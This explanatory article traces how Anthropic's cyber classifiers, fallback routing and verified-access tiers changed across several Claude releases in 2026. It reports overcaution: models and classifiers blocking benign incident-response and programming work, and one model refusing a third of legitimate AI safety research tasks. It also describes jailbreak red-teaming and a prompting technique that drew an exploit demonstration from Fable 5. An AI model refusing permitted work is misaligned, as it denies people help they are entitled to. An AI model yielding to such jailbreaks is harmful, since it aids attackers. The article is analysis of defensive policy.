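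The Register's article appeared on 23 April, so its figure for April covers at most 23 days, and Opus 4.7 was available for only the last eight. Some of the complaints may well be about Opus 4.6, but the figure for the whole month was presumably higher.

Publicity also prompts complaints. A Reddit thread calling Opus 4.7 a serious regression received 2,300 upvotes within 48 hours, according to Rentier Digital, and a joke about Claude Code "taking a brave moral stance" against an email program spread from X to Hacker News. People who had ignored an odd error could now see that others had it too and that complaining might help. The person who started the *Regression* thread did so for this reason, believing that Anthropic had dealt with the fault before only because of a discussion on Hacker News.

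People who file complaints are also unrepresentative. Someone whose work goes smoothly has no reason to open a GitHub issue, and most people who get a single error probably try again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned strange refusals by Opus 4.7, some of them unresolved, but in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* he still judged it a substantial improvement over Opus 4.6. A count of GitHub issues would reflect the refusals but not that overall judgment.

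An AI system compiled the tally, and the result depends heavily on what it counted. Rentier Digital writes of "hundreds of issues" about refusals in the same month, roughly ten times The Register's figure. Both could be correct, because Rentier Digital was interested in the malware reminder, which produces refusals without any usage-policy error, while The Register counted usage-policy complaints. An AI that sorts issues by their titles could easily confuse the two, or count several reports of one fault separately.

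GitHub numbers the entries in each project in order, so issue numbers can be used to estimate how many entries Claude Code's project received. The issue about the five subagents, number 49363, can't be older than 16 April, when Anthropic released the version it concerns. *Cluster tracker*, an unofficial tracker by yurukusa (2026), dates number 60366 to 18 May. The project therefore received about 11,000 entries in roughly a month. If the pace was similar earlier in April, 30 complaints in 23 days would be about 0.4% of the total. Usage-policy errors were a small part of what people complained about, but this share doesn't measure how often the errors happened.

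In late May, yurukusa still listed the false positives as unresolved on the tracker. Anthropic had not commented on the main issue, and an automated program had grouped three chains of duplicate reports. Anthropic may have adjusted its classifiers without announcing it, but the users who had filed those reports had no way of knowing.

In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that the model refused 0.28% of harmless test requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. This result appears to conflict with users' complaints.

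They probably measured different things. Anthropic describes the result as a refusal rate, and its April hacking scores also came from the model with its blocks off. So the test very probably left out the classifiers, although the term "refusal rate" alone doesn't prove it. If so, a user of Opus 4.7 could get fewer refusals from the model and more blocks from the classifiers.

The refusal rate fell by 0.43 percentage points, so the improvement would disappear if the classifiers on Opus 4.7 blocked an additional 0.43% of harmless requests compared with those on Opus 4.6. If they blocked more than that, users would be stopped more often than before. Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.56% of harmless programming sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because a session contains many requests, but it suggests that an effect large enough to cancel the improvement is realistic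 for people who program all day.

Even with the classifiers on, a test made up of separate questions, such as how to reset a forgotten password, could miss most of these refusals because it leaves out what came before them. The Cursor users were sending trivial messages at the end of long conversations about real projects, and the subagents refused only after reading several files with the reminder attached.

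A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate in one field. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* cites an example from the same system card. In a test of legitimate AI safety research, Opus 4.7 still refused to help in 33% of cases, over a hundred times its 0.28% refusal rate on harmless requests in general. Programmers who handle passwords and network connections may likewise run into the cyber blocks more often than the average user.

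Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the share of ordinary Opus 4.7 traffic that its cyber classifiers block, ideally with a separate figure for programming. It has published such a figure for its newest weapons classifiers, but not for the cyber blocks on Opus 4.7.

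## How the safeguards changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic has published more about the blocks on its later models than about those on Opus 4.7. In the five months after Opus 4.7's release, it sharply widened the blocks for one model and then narrowed them again. It also began passing many flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them.

| Model | Cyber work blocked by default | What happened to a flagged request | Anthropic's reason |
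|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | Prohibited and high-risk dual use | Stopped | Same policy as for Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5, 9 June | The same, plus many lower-risk requests | Opus 4.8 answered it | Mythos-class hacking skills, and a wish to release the model quickly |
| Opus 5, 24 July | Prohibited and high-risk dual use, and searches for flaws in compiled programs | Opus 4.8 answered it, by default in Anthropic's own apps | Programmers need to find flaws in their own code |
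| Opus 5.5, 22 September | Same policy as Opus 5, with a wider safety margin | Same as Opus 5 | Hacking skills at least equal to those of Mythos 5.1 |

### Opus 4.8: the same rules, applied more strictly

Opus 4.8 kept the three categories from Opus 4.7, but its safeguards blocked more. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws in the CyberGym test, compared with 73.1% for Opus 4.7. With safeguards on, Anthropic measured reproduction rates of 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 7.1% for Opus 4.7.

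Anthropic did not explain the difference, but retrained probes may be the cause. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so Anthropic presumably has to train a new probe for each release, and the new one can be stricter under the same written rules. The lower score isn't purely an improvement, because the test resembles a search for vulnerabilities, which the rules allowed.

In the launch post, Anthropic announced plans for a more capable class of model and wrote that such models "require stronger cyber safeguards before they can be generally released". It released a model in that class twelve days later.

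### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards, and gave Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. With safeguards off, the model wrote a complete exploit in 88.4% of attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was the broad release that the trial on Opus 4.7 had been leading up to. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it now because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

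According to Anthropic, the blocks covered exploits and other steps of an attack, such as exploring a network and moving from machine to machine. In July Anthropic published a longer list that split ordinary dual use into low-risk and benign categories. Scanning publicly accessible systems counted as low-risk. Debugging, incident response and taking malware apart to study it counted as benign, although in May Claude Code had blocked AppSec Santa's author for asking how a worm stole access tokens.

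Anthropic now treated helping to find a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models could find it, and as high-risk if they couldn't. It wanted to block the high-risk searches. The rule makes sense as a description of Anthropic's concern, but it is difficult for a classifier to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. Anthropic didn't say how the classifier was supposed to distinguish the two. That difficulty may be one reason the blocks also caught a lot of ordinary searches for vulnerabilities.

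The classifiers block some harmless requests mainly because Anthropic intended them to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though the company thinks they are probably harmless. This is much like lowering a probe's threshold. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches the harmless requests in the margin first, and has to get much further to reach the dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and acknowledged that it still blocked "a large fraction" of low-risk dual use.

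In the launch post, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all the classifiers, including those for biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), so the share for cybersecurity alone was lower. It is also an average over all Fable 5 users, most of whom had no reason to mention an exploit, so a security analyst could still have triggered the safeguards in most sessions.

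Anthropic also began keeping all requests to Mythos-class models, and the responses, for 30 days. Classifiers judge one conversation at a time, and Anthropic wanted the records so it could detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives.

### What happens when a request falls back

On Fable 5, Anthropic introduced fallback, which hands a flagged request to a less capable model instead of stopping it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how fallback works on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

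The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads to answer it, including uploaded files, web search results, Claude's memory of earlier conversations and material from connected services such as e-mail. If a receptionist asks Opus 5 to summarize a folder about the building's door locks, and the folder contains a penetration tester's exploit, the classifiers may flag the request even though the receptionist typed nothing about hacking.

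This is annoying for the receptionist, but an attacker could easily defeat a check limited to typed messages by putting the harmful instructions in a file and typing only a request to follow them.

If the cyber classifier flags a request, Claude runs it again on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. The flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message before switching.

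Opus 4.8 has its own blocks, so it may stop the request too. If users turn fallback off, a flag pauses the conversation and they choose what to do. Programs that use Claude through the API get no automatic fallback unless the developer sets it up. Without it, a flagged request returns a technically successful response with a reason for stopping, and a program that doesn't check that reason could treat the response as an ordinary answer.

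The classifiers can also stop an answer partway through. Under Anthropic's billing rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, customers whose requests are "blocked midstream" pay for the text they had already received. Anthropic's wording for Opus 4.7 did not make clear whether this could happen.

Fallback makes a large safety margin much easier to justify. A harmless request in the margin usually still gets an answer, though from the weaker Opus 4.8. A clearly harmful request must also get past the blocks on Opus 4.8, and even then it reaches a model that is far worse at building exploits. The weaker answers are a problem for people who chose the stronger model because their work is difficult, including many defenders.

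### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

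If the tests are right, the argument is strong, because an attacker gains nothing from tricking Fable 5 into work that a freely available model will do. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. But it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic made the model less useful to ordinary programmers to close a gap that, by its own account, had exposed nothing dangerous. The need to get the model back on sale probably explains that choice better than the measured risk alone.

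### Complaints about Fable 5

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that in his first tests, Fable 5 sent his routine work in incident response, attack detection and basic forensics (examining a machine after a break-in) to Opus 4.8. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be detecting the topic of cybersecurity instead of separating harmless requests from malicious ones.

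Anthropic's July list supports Lee's complaint. It classifies incident response and threat hunting as benign, so blocking this work was a mistake even by Anthropic's own rules. CSO's explanation is plausible, since probes can learn to detect a subject, but a classifier that distinguished benign from harmful work quite well would also block benign work if its safety margin were very wide. Lee's tests can't show which explanation is correct.

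Programmers had similar complaints. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model*, many users considered the restrictions heavy-handed and found Fable 5 unusable for some tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that users had criticized the safeguards as too strict for coding, cybersecurity, some biological research and AI model development. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

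Anthropic's reply to complaints was consistent. It had warned at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company said in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. Anthropic had therefore conceded the main complaint in advance, and the remaining disagreement was about how much frustration a quick release justified.

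### A probe and a second check on Opus 5

Opus 5, released on 24 July, was the first model whose cyber safeguards Anthropic described in detail. A probe reads the activations for all traffic and passes any exchange it flags to a language model trained as a classifier. Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation, but it hasn't published how it combines them. Fable 5 very probably worked the same way, because Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's cyber classifier also applied to Opus 5, with one exception.

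Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful cyber exchanges, including imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from automated attackers and gave extra weight to long tasks in which Claude works as an agent, because these could enable large-scale abuse.

In the invented example of a million requests, the probe at its medium threshold flagged 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. Suppose the second stage dismisses more flags than in the earlier calculation, keeping 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves 855 harmful requests and about 250 harmless ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags are correct.

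| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, medium threshold | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Both stages, medium threshold | 855 | 250 | 77% |
| Both stages, low threshold | 891 | 1,499 | 37% |

The second stage lets through 95 harmful requests that the probe had caught. The company can make up some of this loss by lowering the probe's threshold, as in the last row, and letting the second stage remove most of the extra false positives. The system then wrongly flags about 35 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches, compared with about 620 when the probe works alone. The language model reads about 3% of all traffic instead of 0.6%, which is still a small share.

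As before, the calculation assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

### Source code and compiled programs

The exception on Opus 5 concerned searching for vulnerabilities. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. Compiling it produces a binary, the version a computer runs, which is hard for people to read. Companies often sell the binary and keep the source code private.

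Opus 5 could search source code for vulnerabilities for any customer, but Anthropic still blocked it from searching for them in binaries. Anthropic argued that finding mistakes in source code is a core part of writing software, for both professionals and hobbyists, and that every flaw a programmer fixes before release is one fewer for attackers to exploit. It wrote that searching a binary is "more commonly an offensive technique", because attackers often don't have the source code.

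The rule is a clever way around the problem that a security tester and an attacker can send the same request. Someone who pastes in the source code of a door-lock controller, for example, probably works for the company that makes it. Having the code is weak evidence of permission to test it, but Anthropic can get that evidence from the request without verifying who sent it.

It is much weaker evidence for open-source software, because anyone can download the code. Mythos Preview found flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, which are all open source, so an attacker could have searched the same code. Anthropic would presumably answer that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws, and that the safeguards still block the next step, writing the exploit.

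The rule also leaves out some defenders. The owner of the office building bought the door-lock controller as a binary and can't get the source code, so Claude will help the manufacturer check the product but won't help the owner. Anthropic acknowledged that people sometimes have harmless reasons to search a binary. These users may still get some help, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, whose rules don't block ordinary searches for vulnerabilities.

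Opus 5 was weaker at exploiting flaws than at finding them, which supported the rule. In the OSS-Fuzz test, it found at least a crash on 79.4% of targets, about the same as Mythos 5 at 80%, but it completed 4 exploits to Mythos 5's 13. In the Firefox test, it wrote a complete exploit in 52.4% of attempts, well below Mythos 5's rate. Searching for flaws with Opus 5 was therefore less likely to lead to a working attack than searching with Mythos 5.

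But Opus 5 wrote complete Firefox exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8. AISI, the British testing institute, found that an early version of Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 8 of 10 attempts. It judged that version about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, poorly defended networks. Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, but the model gained these skills through general improvements, as Mythos Preview had.

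These results make the description of the safeguards in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* misleading. The post calls them similar to those on Opus 4.8, apart from stronger limits on a narrow range of cyber tasks. The system card, published the same day, compares them to Fable 5's and puts their coverage of harmful requests "far above prior non-Fable models". Programmers would notice something closer to what the launch post describes, while the system card better matches what penetration testers would notice.

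### Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5

On 1 September Anthropic also allowed its strongest public model to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the model could find flaws but not develop exploits for them, and that penetration testing, exploit generation and searches of binaries would still go to an Opus model. The government had restricted the model's predecessor in June over a technique for finding flaws.

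Opus 5.5 launched on 22 September. It matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported, so the ordinary Opus line now offered Mythos-class hacking ability. The written policy was the same as for Opus 5, but Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" because of the model's abilities and said it was working to reduce false positives in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, it was the first Opus model to launch with safeguards comparable to Fable 5.1's. Six days later, Anthropic extended these limits to its cheaper Sonnet line (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*).

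A programmer who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore run into more blocks even though the rules were the same. This may be what happened to van de Meer, whose session was interrupted within days of the release. Verification did not immediately solve the problem, because approved customers got fewer blocks only on Opus 5 and older models.

### Measurements of misuse caught and harmless work blocked

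Anthropic tested Opus 5's safeguards against an automated attacker, a language model without safety training. The attacker could send up to 400 requests per session, was told when a classifier had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point to try something else. Its tasks included encrypting files for ransom and stealing data, and a program checked whether each attempt had worked. The attacker very rarely succeeded, at about the same rate as against Fable 5. Anthropic noted in June that most tasks in this kind of test were simple and didn't resemble real attacks.

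Outside testers also had little success. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one task, using prompting that Anthropic didn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and an automated attacker run by the security company Gray Swan failed at every task, with 150 attempts at each. Testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

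These results are good evidence that getting past the blocks takes work, but weaker evidence about what a patient, well-funded group could do in months. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks completely. It also says it found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for these models. That claim is narrower than it sounds, because severity on the scale Anthropic proposed in July depends partly on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with tools already available. A technique that gives access to nothing new gets the lowest rating, however reliably it works.

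Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as large a share of Anthropic's harmful test examples as Fable 5's did, and a far larger share than Opus 4.8's. But flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so it will answer some of the harmful requests that Opus 5's classifiers catch. In those cases, protection depends mostly on Opus 4.8 being worse at hacking.

How often the safeguards interrupt harmless work is harder to measure. Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. It promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Anthropic never published a baseline for cybersecurity alone, so nobody outside the company can convert these reductions into error rates.

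Part of the 60% drop came from allowing searches for vulnerabilities, which changed the rule and not the classifier's ability to apply it, so the figure also doesn't measure an improvement in accuracy. If "previous" refers to the safeguards in force just before the change, the baseline is the stricter July classifier, and the reduction would look larger than if it were measured from the June launch.

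Anthropic also checked how often Opus 5's classifiers blocked defensive work. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cybersecurity traffic, and Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did. Real traffic makes this a better test than invented questions would, but the language model graded sessions by Anthropic's own policy, so blocking work that the policy wrongly treats as offensive wouldn't count as a mistake. The sample also can't include requests from people who had given up on Claude after earlier blocks.

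Under its billing rules, Anthropic charges for requests that a classifier blocks before Claude has written anything if the subject is biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. It explained that these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic doesn't charge for such requests when they are blocked for cybersecurity, which implies that the cyber classifiers still had a higher false-positive rate than the classifiers for those three categories.

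Refusal rates do not reflect any of this. Fable 5 itself refused only 0.01% of harmless test requests through the API, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8, yet it drew the strongest complaints. Anthropic ran these tests without its real-time classifiers. It described its May tests of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 the same way, which makes it more likely that the low refusal rate it reported for Opus 4.7 in April also excluded requests blocked by the classifiers.

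### What Anthropic learned from Opus 4.7

The clearest documented use of Opus 4.7 is that Anthropic tested Opus 5's classifiers on a sample of Opus 4.7 traffic. The trial helped because Anthropic needed examples of what defenders ask for. However, the company used the sample to measure a change and didn't say that the sample had prompted the change.

In its launch posts for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic didn't attribute any specific change in the cyber safeguards to Opus 4.7. It described Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of earlier work and wrote that it had been improving its safeguards "over the past few months", a period that includes the trial. It had also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. Anthropic introduced the stricter July classifier because of the Amazon report, allowed searches of source code because programmers needed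 them, and widened the margin on Opus 5.5 because of the model's abilities. It presented the changes in Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback.

Opus 4.7 may have mattered more than these explanations suggest, because Anthropic said in the Fable 5 post that Opus 4.6 "does not have blocking cyber safeguards". This is hard to reconcile with the cyber blocks that Claude Code users reported in early April, before Opus 4.7 launched. Anthropic could have removed those blocks by June, or they could have come from a system that it doesn't count as a cyber safeguard. Still, Anthropic's statement weakens the case that Opus 4.6 had such blocks first. If Opus 4.7 was the first model with them, most of what Anthropic knew in June about blocking real cyber requests came from less than eight weeks of experience with Opus 4.7 and, at the end, Opus 4.8.

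## The three access tiers introduced in October 2026

In September, the wider blocks on Opus 5.5 interrupted people whom the Cyber Verification Program couldn't help because it covered only older models. Anthropic closed that gap on 6 October 2026, when *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access to replace the single level. Every tier includes the company's strongest models. The new program also includes Project Glasswing, which had been the main way to use a Mythos model without the cyber blocks.

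The plan dates back to at least June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* proposed giving Mythos-class capabilities to many more organizations for specific defensive tasks. The need had grown by October because, according to Anthropic, the default safeguards on its newest models "block most cyber work".

### What each tier allows

The table follows Anthropic's help page as it stood after 9 November, when the company added Mythos 5.2.

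| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing and red-teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized penetration testing and red-teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
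| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Plans | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API |
| Users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Models | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models | Same | Same |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, API keys replaced at least every seven days, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Same as Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

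The models are the same in all three columns. In April, Anthropic limited the risk from Mythos Preview by choosing who could use it. Now anyone with a Pro subscription and a photo ID who can describe their security work can apply for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic relies much more on the blocks that remain in that person's tier.

Suppose the owner of the office building hears that the door-lock controller has a flaw. The owner's security staff can use Defense Access to check whether the flaw exists. Writing code that uses the flaw to open the doors is exploit development, which needs Red Team Access. These tasks can be almost the same, since the most convincing way to confirm a flaw is to exploit it. The help page lists "validating exploits" as an example of work that may need the Cyber Verification Program, but it doesn't specify how much of an exploit a Defense member can write.

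Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. These are Anthropic's examples, so other things may be forbidden too.

The list in the September approval e-mail named particular tools and techniques, including command-and-control infrastructure. The new list mostly names harms and doesn't include it. Red Team Access covers the development of offensive tools, so Anthropic very probably now allows command-and-control infrastructure under that tier, though it doesn't mention it by name.

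Existing members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access, the top tier, and, according to the October version of Anthropic's help page, don't need new approval for current models. Anthropic describes the tier as being for teams that test power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, but Glasswing's members also include companies that make browsers and cloud software. Glasswing members qualify because Anthropic had already vetted them, regardless of what they test.

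Members of the old Cyber Verification Program didn't have to reapply. They keep their access to older models on the old terms, and Anthropic assigns them to a "relevant" tier for newer models.

### Application and review

An organization submits one application through Anthropic's online portal. In October, Anthropic aimed to reply within seven business days and placed each applicant in the highest tier that the information supported. It has since set targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but it has set no target for Specialized Access. Red Team reviews were running late because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a decision on a higher one, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

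Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a government photo ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie.

Anthropic requires applicants for Red Team Access to submit documents. A company's own red team has to show that the company has a real security program, for example through a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also has to name its leader, show its testers' certifications or past work, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation addresses whether the tests are authorized, which an ID check can't establish, but it still depends on the applicant telling the truth.

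The October help page also listed reasons Anthropic might reject an organization. The organization's main business might have little to do with cyber defense, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force the organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This caution seems reasonable for a program meant to get flaws fixed, because a spy agency may well expect its contractors to keep the flaws they find secret and use them.

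The later help page explains how a government red team can apply, so this isn't a ban on governments. The page no longer lists the reasons for rejection, but Anthropic may still be applying them.

Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't explain what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. A European grid operator might reasonably dislike having the US government involved in deciding which tools it can use to test its own network. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, including ones outside the United States.

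### Stored data and stolen accounts

The program still requires data storage by default, for 30 days with Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organizations already exempt from storage for Fable or Mythos models can keep their exemption, which lets them use every model in the program with zero data retention for internal work.

Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers would store the exchanges in cloud infrastructure they control, where automated monitoring would run on them. This could suit a bank that doesn't want descriptions of its unpatched flaws on someone else's servers. The system wasn't generally available as of the later help page.

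Only organizations with a storage exemption can use the program on Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock still doesn't support the human review that the program normally requires. Anthropic keeps less data from these organizations than from other customers.

From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require Defense Access members to use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a physical security key that won't work on a fake website. Members will also have to stop using long-lived API keys. An API key works like a password that a program sends with each request, and a thief who copies it can use it until it expires. Anthropic recommends replacing these keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a system its owner already runs and receives a short-lived credential.

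These rules make approved accounts harder to steal, which matters more than it would have in April because a stolen account now gives access to Mythos instead of Opus 4.7.

Anthropic can enforce only some of these requirements. Its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the key settings meet the requirements, but for background checks and company devices, Anthropic relies largely on what the organization tells it. The instructions for the upper tiers are also inconsistent. Under the list of requirements for Red Team Access, the organization must replace its keys at least every seven days, but under the setup steps it must turn API keys off. An applicant would be wise to plan for the stricter rule.

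### Internal work, services and products

Approval covers only internal use, meaning work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. Using the program's models on behalf of customers requires separate approval for each service or product.

| Type of customer work | What the customer can do | Status after 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work, such as a report, that the member's staff have reviewed | Open |
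| Constrained product | Use a tool built on Claude, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data storage on |
| Unconstrained product | Give the model instructions or see its responses as written | Not open |

Constrained products were not open either when the program started in October. Anthropic is opening these categories in an order that follows its August argument about the risk of direct access to a model. A customer who can type anything could steer Claude as freely as a member can, without going through the member's checks.

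### A bug-bounty hunter, a testing firm and a power company

An independent bug-bounty hunter can apply for Defense Access as an individual and might get an answer in two days. Bounty research counts as internal use, even though the software belongs to someone else, as long as the hunter follows the program's rules and isn't working for a client. On a Pro plan, the hunter must buy usage credits to use Mythos. On Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable together can use up to half of the weekly allowance.

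The hunter can then ask Claude to check whether a suspected flaw is real, but may get stuck if the company running the bounty wants proof that an attacker could exploit it. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. Approval under the earlier single-level program also covered basic penetration testing and red-teaming, so the new rules allow individual hunters to do a narrower range of work, though on a much stronger model. Someone who joined before October might have broader permission on Opus 5 than on Opus 5.5.

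A hunter with a registered one-person company may have a way around this. A testing firm can support a Red Team application with a single recent credit in the CVE catalog, the public list of known software flaws, if the credit is in the firm's name. The company would still need the required plan and security controls, including background checks, and Anthropic warns that meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

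Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to leave the application to the testing firm, so the penetration-testing firm hired by the office building's owner must submit its own. A CVE credit, a testing accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, is enough evidence for an established firm. A small firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and show redacted proof of recent work.

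Red Team Access alone doesn't let the firm test the locks, because the building belongs to a client. The firm also needs approval for a managed service, which it can request only after joining. That approval takes about another week, so the firm should expect to wait at least three weeks in total, and probably longer given the current delays. Once it is approved, up to 75 members of its testing team can use Claude to write the exploit. Each administrator of the firm's Anthropic account counts toward that limit, and if the firm exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back under.

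A security firm's client gets a report and never uses Claude. But the firm's requests will contain details of the client's unpatched flaws, and the exemption from data storage is only for internal use. As the rules are written, even a firm that has the exemption would apparently have to let Anthropic store exchanges about its clients' flaws. Some clients will object, and their contracts may not allow it.

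The help page recommends Defense Access for most operators of critical infrastructure and advises them not to assume they belong in Specialized Access, even though power grids are one of Anthropic's examples for that tier. At a power company, Defense Access would cover the staff who investigate alarms and analyze malware, which is most of the security department's work. If the company has its own red team, that team can apply for Red Team Access and use the company's legal security obligations as part of its evidence.

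The company's red team would need Specialized Access to attack the systems that control the grid, at least for work that Red Team Access blocks. The company can hold all three tiers at once if it keeps each in a separate workspace or role. Presumably, a tester with Specialized Access may prove that an attacker could switch off a substation but may not damage one, because the ban on physical damage applies in every tier.

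Many power companies have no red team and too few staff to use any tier. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program for companies like these. It sends engineers, models and research on attackers to the people who protect operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation among the partners. The program is probably more useful to a small utility than permission to run a penetration test, but Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers, so most utilities will have to wait.

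### Complaints from the spring

Some of the people who had trouble with the blocks or the original program are clearly better off, and others are in about the same position as before.

| Earlier complaint | Rule since October | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval had no effect on the newest models | Every tier includes them | Yes |
| Users of Cursor or GitHub Copilot had no Anthropic account to exempt | They can link a free Anthropic account through the platform | Only if the platform takes part |
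| The program didn't cover Bedrock | Customers with a storage exemption can join | For few customers |
| Anthropic didn't define who counted as a defender | It publishes the evidence it wants for Red Team Access | Partly |
| Red teams couldn't build the systems that control broken-into machines | Red Team Access covers offensive tools | Probably |
| Claude blocked harmless biology work | The program changes only the cyber safeguards | No |

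The third-party rule is the biggest practical improvement for programmers, because linking lets Anthropic approve one customer of a platform without approving the rest.

Anthropic also made its decisions easier to predict, since a testing firm can now compare itself with a list before it applies. But the decisions are no easier to contest. Anthropic can still review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

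Helton, the red-teamer who passed the April check in a few days, thought it was too weak. The check is now much stricter for red-teamers, while Defense Access still requires little more than an ID and a description. Checking red-teamers more closely seems sensible, since most of the blocks on offensive work are supposed to still apply to Defense members. But this depends on the blocks working, and Helton's experience after his approval suggests that they didn't always.

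People with no connection to security work gain the least from the tiers. A company can give Defense Access to developers whose work relates to security, but someone building a web calculator shouldn't need to show a passport to avoid false positives. Those users depend on Anthropic improving the default classifiers.

### Fewer blocks on Fable 5.2

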